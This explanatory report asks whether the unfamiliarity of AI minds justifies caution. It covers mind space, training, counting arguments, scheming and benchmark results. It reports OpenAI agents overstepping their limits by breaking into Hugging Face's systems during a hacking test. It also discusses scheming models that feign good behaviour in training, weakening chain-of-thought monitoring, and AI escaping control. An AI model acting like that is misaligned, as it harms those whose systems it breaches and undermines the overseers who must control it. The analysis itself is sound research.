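# Does the novelty of machine minds justify caution about advanced AI?

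## What does it mean to call a machine mind new or alien?

A "machine mind" is an artificial intelligence (AI) system described by what it can do, represent and aim at, whether or not it is conscious. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people who study or build them regard them as a new kind of mind, because they come from training instead of evolution and seem to lack the drives of living things. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, titled a September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. Some people infer from this unfamiliarity that humanity should be cautious about building more powerful systems, an inference called the "argument from unfamiliarity" in this report.

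### Novelty, alienness and opacity

Calling a machine mind "unfamiliar" can mean at least three things, and people in the debate often conflate them. A machine mind is novel if nobody has long experience with systems of its kind. It is alien if it differs from human minds in origin, abilities, goals or concepts. It is opaque if we cannot tell from its inner workings why it acts as it does.

An octopus is alien but not new. It differs markedly from us in habitat, body and nervous system, yet in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2024) counts it as only mildly exotic. A diver can follow one around, look it in the eye and put strange objects within its reach. Much about the animal remains puzzling, but people have fished for octopuses since antiquity, and biologists have studied them closely enough that the UK Parliament recognised them in law as sentient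 in 2022.

A new human colleague is opaque but not alien. Nobody can inspect her neurons and read off why she prefers one plan to another, and the biologist Michael Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, points out that we do not yet know how we ourselves work, even though we know a lot about the parts. Her employer still hands over the keys after an interview and a couple of references. She is one of a kind with which everyone has lifelong experience: she will get tired, want to be paid, and probably feel embarrassed if someone catches her in a lie. These expectations sometimes fail, but people know roughly how they fail. (She is also new to the office, of course. Novelty in the relevant sense concerns the kind, not the individual.)

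Something can be new without being opaque, as a new bridge design is. The first bridge of its type has no record of surviving storms, but engineers can work through the drawings, compute the load on each member and explain what every cable is for. The bridge could still collapse under a load that nobody thought to compute.

Few people dispute that language models are new and opaque. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has even four years of experience with it, and experience with an old model applies to its successor only to the extent that the two are alike. People disagree much more about how alien these systems are, and the answer depends on evidence about how they represent things and behave.

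It matters whether someone means novelty, opacity or alienness, because these properties fade in different ways, if they fade at all. Novelty fades with use and time. Research on a system's internals can reduce its opacity. Alienness can remain after the other two are gone. An octopus is as different from us as it was two thousand years ago, even though people now know it better.

The word "alien" also has several meanings in writing about AI, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Some writers mean a system's origin and its uneven profile of abilities. Others mean goals that differ from ours but can still be described in ordinary terms, or scientific ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once someone states them. The paper adds a stronger possibility, that a model might use internal distinctions for which humans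 have no adequate concept. A researcher might then locate a pattern inside the model, measure when it is active and show what changes when she alters it, but still be unable to say what it stands for. Her work would make the model less opaque, but it would still be alien in this sense. This is still a hypothesis. The paper's formal argument shows that there are more possible distinctions than finite human descriptions, but experiments still have to test whether any trained model uses a distinction that can't be translated into human terms.

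### Mind space

People who call machine minds alien usually picture a mind space, the set of all possible minds, in which human minds are one small part. The phrase goes back to the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, thinks it had more influence on AI researchers than Sloman believes.

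Sloman observed that there is more than one sort of mind. Adults differ from infants, and humans from chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Machines differ from all of these and from each other, since two identical computers behave differently when they run different programs. He proposed to survey what various systems can and can't do, including internal acts such as recognising a face, and then to explain which mechanisms give them those abilities. He rejected a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He also rejected a smooth scale from the thermostat to the human being, because he expected many discontinuities. If he was right, there is no single answer to how alien a system is, since it could be similar to us in its use of language and very different in almost everything else.

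Shanahan took up the phrase in his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*. His map includes minds that evolved elsewhere in the universe, minds that could have evolved on Earth under different conditions, and artificial minds. Its two axes are likeness to humans and capacity for consciousness. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) returns to the diagram and asks where language models belong on it. A brick is low on both axes. The region of high consciousness and very low human-likeness, which he calls the "void of inscrutability", is empty. He argues that this is because the word "conscious" would have no use in describing an entity whose behaviour made no sense to us at all, however complex that behaviour was.

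Shanahan puts language models at the edge of that void. Their command of language is very human-like, but he otherwise considers them more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, which all have bodies and share a biological heritage with us. He concedes that the diagram serves a rhetorical purpose and would not withstand close philosophical scrutiny. An obvious weakness is that its single axis of human-likeness combines the very differences that Sloman wanted to keep separate.

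Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, describes a more dramatic map. In his description, quoted in *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and minds in general fill the rest of a huge map. This suggests that a mind from elsewhere on the map would probably be very unlike ours.

Yampolskiy tries to formalize this picture. He treats every mind as a program, and every program as a string of binary digits and therefore a whole number, which makes minds countable. To show that there are infinitely many, he takes a mind *M* with a favourite number *N*, copies it, changes the favourite number to *N* + 1, and repeats without end. Only about 100 billion humans have ever lived, so human minds are a finite part of this infinite set.

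The proof is valid if its assumptions are granted, but it gives very little support to the claim that machine minds will be alien, because the infinitely many minds in it differ from *M* only in their favourite number. The process that selects which minds people build, not the size of mind space, determines how different from us those minds will be. For language models, that process starts from human writing.

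None of this requires the system to be conscious. *Conscious exotica* borrows the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition does not mention experience. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, is inclined to think that general intelligence does not need consciousness, and can imagine a machine that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness matters more to what people might owe a machine mind than to whether they should be careful about building one.

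### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are too.

Training begins with a huge collection of text, most of it written by humans. For each position in the text, an algorithm looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty of −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 1 if it gave one half, and 3 if it gave one eighth. The algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and makes that change. Over many repetitions, the model picks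 up whatever patterns in the text help to lower the penalty, including a good deal of grammar, chemistry and chess that nobody wrote into it.

The result is a base model, which continues any sort of text, whether in the voice of a textbook or a villain. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and present a particular character, or persona, usually that of a helpful assistant. Much of this training works by reward. Human raters score the model's answers, or an automatic check tests, for example, whether a program runs or a sum is correct. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of training also produced "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

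Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, likes to quote his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document produces one set of words rather than another. Amodei compares the developer's job to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because developers set the conditions that shape the growth but don't design the internal mechanisms that emerge.

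The comparison to growing crops explains opacity better than it explains newness or alienness. Farmers knew nothing of genetics for thousands of years, but they could rely on wheat because they had long experience of growing it. Language models are opaque in a somewhat similar way, but we don't have that long experience with them. Growing something also doesn't make it alien, because the result depends on what went into it, and much of what went into language models was ordinary human prose.

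### Organic drives

An organic drive is an evolved motive, such as hunger, fear of death or the wish for status. Natural selection favours heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Animals can't calculate how each act will affect the number of their descendants, but they evolved simpler motives that usually led them to act in ways that increased it. Animals that felt an urge to eat when their energy ran low, and fled when something large came at them, left more young than animals that did neither. In social species, rank often brings food, allies and mates, which plausibly explains why so many people care about it. These motives are not desires to reproduce, but they promoted reproduction in the conditions where they evolved. They can misfire in other conditions, as when a taste for sugar leads people to overeat because sugary food is easy to get.

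The algorithm that trains a language model keeps changes that improve predictions or raise reward, and the model faces nothing closely comparable to an animal's need to feed itself or escape predators. Shanahan illustrates this contrast with a robot that runs on a language model. In animals, the needs came first, and brains and then language evolved to serve them. Engineers build the robot in the reverse order, starting with a statistical model of human language and attaching it to a body that has no biological needs.

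Shanahan concludes that the conversational agents of 2024 had no literal needs or desires, "not even a desire to help the user". If such an agent says it wants to go on existing, he regards this as role play, because the agent has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and so no self worth preserving. He allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could bring an agent closer to having one. Some chatbots now keep a memory across conversations, so this part of his case is weaker than when he made it.

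Levin holds that all active agents, whatever they are made of, share certain features, including goal-directed loops of action and perception, vulnerability to damage and a desire to understand the world. On that view, some motives come with being an agent, and evolution is only one way to get them. So even if everyone agrees that a machine mind lacks organic drives, it may still have motives that came from somewhere else. Levin does not claim, however, that present AI systems have anything like a human mind.

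### Four strengths of caution

People who agree that advanced AI calls for caution may want very different things. Their proposals come in roughly four strengths:

- Study more. Governments and companies pay for research on how these systems work and behave, and restrict nothing. This costs money and researchers' time.
- Test before release. Developers may build what they like, but they have to examine a system for dangerous behaviour before the public gets it. This helps only if the tests can detect the danger, and it leaves out any harm that a system does inside the company beforehand.
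- Slow down. Developers, or governments acting on them, hold back the pace at which more capable systems appear, so that study and testing can keep up. The price is delay in whatever good the systems would have done, and possibly the loss of a lead to a less careful competitor.
- Do not build. Everyone leaves some class of system unbuilt, either for good or until some condition is met, and forgoes its benefits for as long as that lasts.

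All four can be forms of precaution, which means giving something up now to guard against a harm of unknown probability. The sacrifice grows steeply down the list, so an argument that justifies one entry may fall far short of justifying the next. If nobody understands a new kind of system, that is a decent reason to study it. To justify slowing down or not building it, people also need some view of how bad the harm could be and whether they could correct a mistake.

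A track record comes mostly from running a system and watching what it does. The strongest option, a ban on building a class of systems, therefore keeps that class new unless theory or experience with weaker systems can substitute for that record.

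## What is the argument from unfamiliarity to caution?

Pachocki helped build the systems he now calls alien. In an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now worries that nobody is prepared for how quickly machine intelligence is rising.

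His premise is that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours. We therefore can't assume that it holds human principles by default, or that it extends them to new cases as a person would. This is a problem of generalisation, meaning how a trained system behaves in situations that its training did not contain. A child who has learned not to steal from shops doesn't need a separate lesson about museums, but developers often can't tell which lesson a machine mind has learned. They want it to keep to decent principles when its instructions are vague, when someone is trying to trick it, and when it believes that nobody is watching.

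Developers have two main ways to teach such principles, and Pachocki thinks both are fragile. The more direct way is to have a grader, usually another AI, score the model's actions against a written specification of good conduct, and to reward the actions that comply. This can work very well in typical cases, but it depends on the range of situations the training covers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

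Developers can also draw on what a model has already learned from human writing. They add examples of good conduct to its training text, or steer it towards the better-behaved characters it has learned. He worries that if developers then reward the model for achieving very hard objectives, it can learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

He thinks there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check behaviour by experiment, and OpenAI's main way of doing this, reading the model's written chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. He also expects jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors.

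He concludes that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Scaling means training with ever more computing power. He hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share a set of safety bars, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. Of the four strengths of caution, this is slowing down, with tests to decide when to speed up again. The best reason he knows for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he doesn't trust alignment to improve faster than capability.

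This case depends mostly on the fragile training methods, the weakening checks and the speed of progress. The premise about origins is a fairly small part of it. That premise removes one reason for confidence that we have with other people, but it doesn't show that a machine mind will have bad principles.

### Other people who make the argument

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He says we predict other people by imagining what we would do in their place, which works because human brains share most of their design. The same habit misleads us about minds unlike ours. Pulp magazines, for example, used to show a monster from another planet carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a separate evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky offers his map of the space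 of possible minds as a reason to distrust such guesses.

Yudkowsky warns against any blanket prediction about what "AIs" will do, since the word covers too many possible systems. The chapter therefore doesn't infer from the map that AI will be hostile. In his view, safety depends on finding and building a particular design whose effects its builders can foresee.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more definite. They argue that training rewards outward behaviour, which many different inner preferences could produce. In their view, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) could end up with any of a vast range of preferences, and very few of these would be best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with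 anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt.

Anthropic draws a much milder conclusion. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, calls Claude a "genuinely novel kind of entity". It points out that Claude can lack persistent memory, can run as many instances at once, and may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. It also says that Claude may be humanlike in many ways, because it emerged mostly from a record of human experience. The summary in the web version applies the claim of novelty to sophisticated AIs in general.

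Askell and colleagues conclude from this that Claude's independence should be limited. They ask Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, and they promise it more autonomy as trust grows. They do not conclude that nobody should build such systems, but they think a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be building them more cautiously.

People who agree that machine minds are unfamiliar recommend anything from close supervision to a ban, so they must be adding different premises. Writing out three versions of the argument in full shows what those premises are.

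### Trust without a track record

1. People should trust a system only as far as they have insight into its intentions and abilities, or a record of how it has behaved.
2. Nobody can yet read a machine mind's intentions reliably from its inner workings.
3. Nobody has a long record of how machine minds behave.
4. So nobody should trust machine minds very far yet.

Askell and colleagues make a similar argument. They write that we usually trust a person or system in proportion to our insight into its intentions and abilities, and that this insight comes from direct checks, a track record, or both.

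People who state the argument briefly tend to leave out premise 2, but the argument fails without it. If researchers could work out in advance what a machine mind would do, as engineers can for a new type of bridge, its newness would matter much less. The argument therefore applies to systems that are both new and opaque, and good enough research on their internals would defeat it even without years of experience with them.

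Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. A popular chatbot holds more conversations in a day than a person holds in a lifetime, so in one sense its record builds up fast. But almost all of this record comes from ordinary use, in which the system could do little damage and people could see most of what it did. Similarly, an employee's ten years of honesty with the petty cash is only partial evidence of how she would behave with the company's whole fortune. Pachocki adds that developers keep placing their systems in environments less and less like those of training. The record of last year's model is therefore weaker evidence about next year's than it would be if the system had stayed the same.

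There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Having no grounds to trust machine minds doesn't give us grounds to distrust them, so ignorance alone leaves open whether they are trustworthy. Askell and colleagues make this point to Claude, telling it that because it is new, older fears about AI need not apply to it and it may have the chance to prove them wrong.

Proponents get from unfamiliarity to caution by comparing possible outcomes. A model may have good or bad values, and it may accept human correction or resist it. If it accepts correction, very little is lost when its values are good, and people can avert a disaster when they are bad. If it resists, the result is catastrophic when its values are bad, and people avoid catastrophe only by luck when they are good.

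This is easy to put in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that the model has bad values, *c* the cost of supervising a good model, and *L* the loss from failing to supervise a bad one. Supervision is worth its cost, if it works, when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *L* is a thousand times *c*, any *p* above roughly one in a thousand is enough to justify caution. The argument therefore works even if the model is probably fine, as long as nobody has the evidence to bring *p* below that figure. The argument's reason for thinking nobody does is the missing record.

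The same inequality limits how much caution the track-record version can support. Study, testing before release and a slow extension of autonomy all have a fairly small *c*, so the argument supports them well. Slowing down has a larger *c*, so a proponent also has to show that capability is growing faster than insight and experience, as Pachocki believes. If developers leave a whole class of systems unbuilt, *c* includes all the good those systems would have done. The lack of a record is then no longer enough to justify the caution, and a proponent of a ban needs some positive estimate of *p*.

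### The size of mind space

1. Mind space is vast.
2. Minds that care about people make up a tiny part of it.
3. A new kind of mind could come from anywhere in mind space.
4. So a new machine mind will probably not care about people.

This version, often called a counting argument, is meant to provide the positive estimate that the track-record version lacks. If it worked, and if a mind that doesn't care about people would be able and inclined to harm them, it would support not building such minds.

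The first two premises are hard to deny, but they establish very little, because minds that care about any particular thing, whether people or postage stamps, are a tiny part of mind space. Premise 3 is the weak one. The argument works only if this premise is read as the stronger claim that a new mind is about equally likely to come from any part of the space.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack this step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target is a narrower claim, that advanced AI systems will probably behave well in training only in order to gain power later, but their reply also works against the broader argument. Counting possibilities shows nothing until someone assigns each a probability. Suppose mind space held a million minds and ten of them cared about people. If training were equally likely to produce each of the million, the chance of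 getting a caring one would be ten in a million. If training instead gave each of those ten a probability of 9 per cent, the chance would be 90 per cent, even though the count is the same.

Belrose and Pope also point out that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that trained networks never generalise. For example, suppose a network has learned from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, and is then shown 100 new ones. There are 2^100 ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with a perfect score on the old ones. Fewer than one in ten quadrillion of these labellings get at least 90 of the 100 right. Someone who treated all labellings as equally likely would expect about 50 correct answers, as with tossing a coin. Trained networks routinely do much better than that, so training must make some possibilities vastly more likely than others.

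A defender can repair the argument by counting settings of the network's parameters instead of its possible behaviours. Among the settings that fit the old photographs, those that implement a fairly simple rule seem to be far more common than those that label new photographs arbitrarily. Counting settings would then correctly predict that networks generalise. But the defender now has to show that, given everything in the training data, more settings produce indifference to people than care for them. Considering the space of possible minds can't establish that, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

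The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a weaker argument, which he calls "hazy", in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He too is writing about AI that behaves well only for strategic reasons. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up like that and still score well in training, and he sees no strong reason to assume that training will avoid them all. So he gives the possibility substantial probability, without assuming that all outcomes are equally likely. Applied to minds that care about people, his argument supports the claim that a new machine mind may well not care about us, but not the stronger claim that it probably will not. This is far from a prediction of doom, but it is a good reason to look for evidence about what training favours, and it makes the *p* in the inequality above too large to ignore.

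Besides the counting argument, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured reproduction and still produced creatures that use contraception. Belrose and Pope's point about probabilities does not affect this comparison, because the comparison is a claim about how training works.

An exchange under the forum post *Claude's new constitution* shows how strongly expectations of advanced AI depend on whether someone initially likens language models to humans or to aliens. One commenter admits that we can inspect and steer human preferences even less than Claude's, but would still expect more from an enhanced human, because the enhancement would preserve human preferences. The commenter expects nothing good from speeding up the cognitive development of a completely alien lifeform. In the thread, Claude's chance of building a good future is rated close to the alien's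 and far below that of a human copied into a computer. But Claude, unlike the alien, learned from human writing, and the comparison holds only if that made little difference to its values.

The count can also be used to argue against caution. Minds that want to dominate people are a tiny part of mind space too, so by the same reasoning a new mind probably wouldn't want to. Proponents answer that power is useful for almost any goal, but that is a separate argument about instrumental goals and doesn't come from the count.

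### Imagining ourselves in its place

1. People predict what others will do largely by imagining themselves in their place.
2. This works only as far as the other mind resembles ours.
3. Machine minds do not resemble ours closely enough.
4. So our ordinary predictions about machine minds will fail, and we should be careful wherever safety depends on them.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* endorses something close to this. If an AI's motivations are alien, people will find it harder to predict how those motivations apply in a given case, and so harder to ensure that they generalise safely the first time a failure would really matter. The essay rightly treats this as an importantly different concern from the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because how predictable a mind is doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

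Premise 1 is true, but people also have other ways to predict behaviour. An octopus keeper learns the animal's habits by watching it. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will win, even though they can't predict its moves by asking what they would play themselves. When imagination fails, we can still use observation, experiment and theory, so the conclusion should be only that we lose one easy and familiar method of prediction.

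Premise 3 depends on evidence about actual systems, and for language models it is at best partly true. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it is trained on human text, and they think it may be desirable to encourage some human-like qualities. In an ordinary conversation, someone who imagines a polite and well-read person in the model's place will predict its answers fairly well.

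This partial success may be more dangerous than complete failure. People would soon stop relying on imagination if it never worked on machine minds, but if it works for months in ordinary use and then fails in an unusual situation, they get no warning. The Hugging Face case looks like a failure of this sort. Most people who refuse on principle to con a company's staff would also refuse to break into its servers, because the same principle covers both. Some criminals do respect one limit and not the other, but we have long experience with them. OpenAI's agents respected the first limit but not the second, so an observer who reasoned from the human case would have guessed wrong.

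The argument gives good support to studying these systems more and testing them before release, since testing lets us observe their behaviour instead of guessing at it. It also suggests giving little weight to how trustworthy a model sounds when someone interviews it like a job candidate. It doesn't justify slowing down by itself, because we may still be able to learn how a system behaves even if we can't imagine ourselves in its place. A proponent of slowing down also has to argue that tests are failing or that developers can't run them fast enough to keep up, and a ban would need a stronger case still.

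### How often people make the argument

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tries to measure this using the Lex Fridman podcast, on which researchers, company founders and writers talk at length, often about AI. It collects what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI in episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models then extracted every conclusion and the premises the guest gave for it. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and produced the final version.

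The models sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. They also added premises that speakers had taken for granted, which 76 per cent of the 1,943 conclusions required. A model could therefore attribute to a speaker something they didn't mean, but two human reviewers checked 200 chains, found no invented content, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

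Of all the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Koçak and colleagues count 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. The models then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story, which gave 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones.

The appendix lists a pessimistic story titled "Alien AI minds evade human understanding", with 5 chains from 4 speakers. It extends the argument about imagining ourselves in an AI's place by adding a catastrophic outcome. In this story, a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, have a body or resemble a human mind. Its thinking, goals or methods may be beyond what people can imagine, so people fail to recognise it, predict it or communicate with it, which allows it to dominate or harm them.

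The chain counts for the 32 pessimistic stories add up to 115, so the five chains about alien minds account for about 4 per cent. The largest group, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, concerns a misaligned superintelligence that eliminates humanity. Its summary includes the mind-space premise that most possible goal structures have no place for humans. However, the models wrote one summary for the whole group, so some of the 12 speakers may not have made that claim. No story in the appendix matches the track-record version exactly. The nearest has 3 chains from 3 speakers, who held that people can't learn alignment by trial and error because the first failure may be fatal.

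The other common fears had little to do with strange minds. Eleven chains were about technology in general outpacing human control, ten about AI that improves itself and escapes control, and nine about capability advancing faster than safety work. These numbers cover only the guests chosen by one podcast's host. They probably understate how many people regard alienness as a supporting reason, because the catalogue sorts each chain by its main causal story.

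Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists in pairs to find the premises on which they disagree. On existential risk, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causal claims, 26 per cent about forecasts and 11 per cent about values. They summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence, asking whether AI is an artefact its makers can anticipate and control or a process whose abilities and failures humans cannot foresee. This dispute is more about opacity and control than about how closely a machine mind resembles ours.

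A few guests drew other conclusions from the same unfamiliarity. One argued that the range of minds people could design is much larger than the range that evolved, so whether an AI has an instinct for self-preservation depends on design choices. Another argued that a superintelligence would be safe because it would be so far beyond us in ability that its interests would not conflict with ours and it would have no reason to fight over human concerns.

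## How unlike human minds are present AI systems?

The argument about imagining ourselves in a machine's place fails if machine minds closely resemble ours, and the argument from mind space is much weaker if training on human writing makes them more like us. Both therefore depend on how different these systems are from us, and they may be similar in some ways and different in others. A system could do what people do by a method that no person uses, or it could share our concepts and still have a character that no human has.

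### Abilities

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released 135 puzzle games that ordinary people could solve but AI systems almost entirely failed to solve. The foundation describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press, but gets no instructions. The player must find out by experimenting what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols (a green cell doesn't mean "go"), so what AI systems have learned from internet text is little help.

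The score rewards players who learn quickly. If a fairly good first-time human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus if it beats the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

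The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them finished. Although many games had six or more finishers, one person who tried all 135 would probably score well under 100 per cent. Even so, successful players typically took about eight minutes per game and far outperformed the best AI.

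The gap shrank within months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That figure comes from the standard setup, which allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It gives every model the same bare interface and lets it carry forward only the notes that it saves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

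The second setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since a human player automatically keeps her train of thought between moves. OpenAI had run into this problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, as OpenAI points out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise its history, it scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so its own baseline was probably higher than 7.8 per cent.) Some of what looked like a deep difference between human and machine minds therefore came from what the test let the model remember.

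Memory doesn't explain all of it, though. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built software by hand to help models manage their history in these games. The software raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it.

Practice may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over the earlier Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The evidence of practice is firmer for the foundation's earlier puzzles, which models receive as grids of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green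 and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as a strong sign that the model had learned from a lot of data about such puzzles.

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as real progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and a definite end.

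Astra doesn't resemble an ordinary human player either. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of the games in its own dense algebraic shorthand, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". On the standard setup, it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off but only 17.5 per cent with a low amount. It would be unusual for a person to solve puzzles worse after thinking a little than after not thinking at all. In these games, AI went from a huge deficit to an advantage over humans within half a year, and it didn't play much like us at either point.

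In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Outward familiarity means acting like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inward familiarity means doing so by the same mechanisms. A pocket calculator that correctly totals a shopping bill is outwardly familiar on that one task but not inwardly familiar at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few people would make.

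They mainly argue against the idea of a single ladder of intelligence, with narrow programs below us, superintelligence above us, and human-level AI somewhere in between. Like Legg and Hutter, they take intelligence to be an ability to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them, so any single score depends on which weights someone chooses. Enthusiasts therefore can't infer from a high IQ score that a model has the broad competence that may accompany such a score in people, and sceptics can't infer from a ridiculous mistake that a model lacks general ability, since people have general ability and are still fooled by optical illusions.

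This seems right, but the idea is hard to test as it stands. Almost any mixture of successes and failures would count as strange, and the idea doesn't predict which tasks a given system will fail. It is useful in practice as a warning against inferring one ability from another. If a job applicant has proved a famous conjecture, an employer can fairly safely assume that he could work out the rules of a simple game, but the official test showed that the same assumption was wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

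### Concepts

A machine could have unfamiliar abilities and still think with human concepts. Researchers look for a network's concepts in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Researchers have found many human concepts in models' activations. Pierucci and colleagues list gender, sentiment, truth, location and political perspective among them. Some are arranged in sensible ways. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, which models use in calculations that wrap around from Sunday to Monday. Other researchers found a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. When they removed it, the model refused much less, and when they added it, the model refused more. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the pattern helps cause refusals.

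It is not very surprising that language models form categories similar to ours, because they learn from human writing, and human categories are among the most useful regularities in it. A bolder explanation is that the world itself pushes all capable systems towards the same concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), named after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an underlying reality, proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

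Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing networks that have nothing in common on the surface. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then checked which items each model placed close together. For example, if the vision model placed a photo of a lighthouse near photos of a harbour and a cliff, they checked whether the language model placed the lighthouse caption near the harbour and cliff captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference.

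In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) then found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. One can see how much of a score comes from this effect by shuffling the items, so that the lighthouse photo gets a caption about soup, and measuring again. Any similarity that remains has nothing to do with shared content. After they corrected for this, the evidence that whole representations converge became much weaker, but the agreement about which items are neighbours persisted. Similarly, two people who draw their town from memory may both put the bakery next to the bank but draw maps with quite different overall shapes.

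Even if models agree with each other, they may not agree with us, because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks could converge on a distinction for which humans have no adequate description. People also wrote the captions in such tests, so some of the agreement may reflect what people choose to mention about a picture. The corrected result supports a modest amount of common structure, which is too little to show that any capable mind must end up with our concepts.

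### How a model adds 36 and 59

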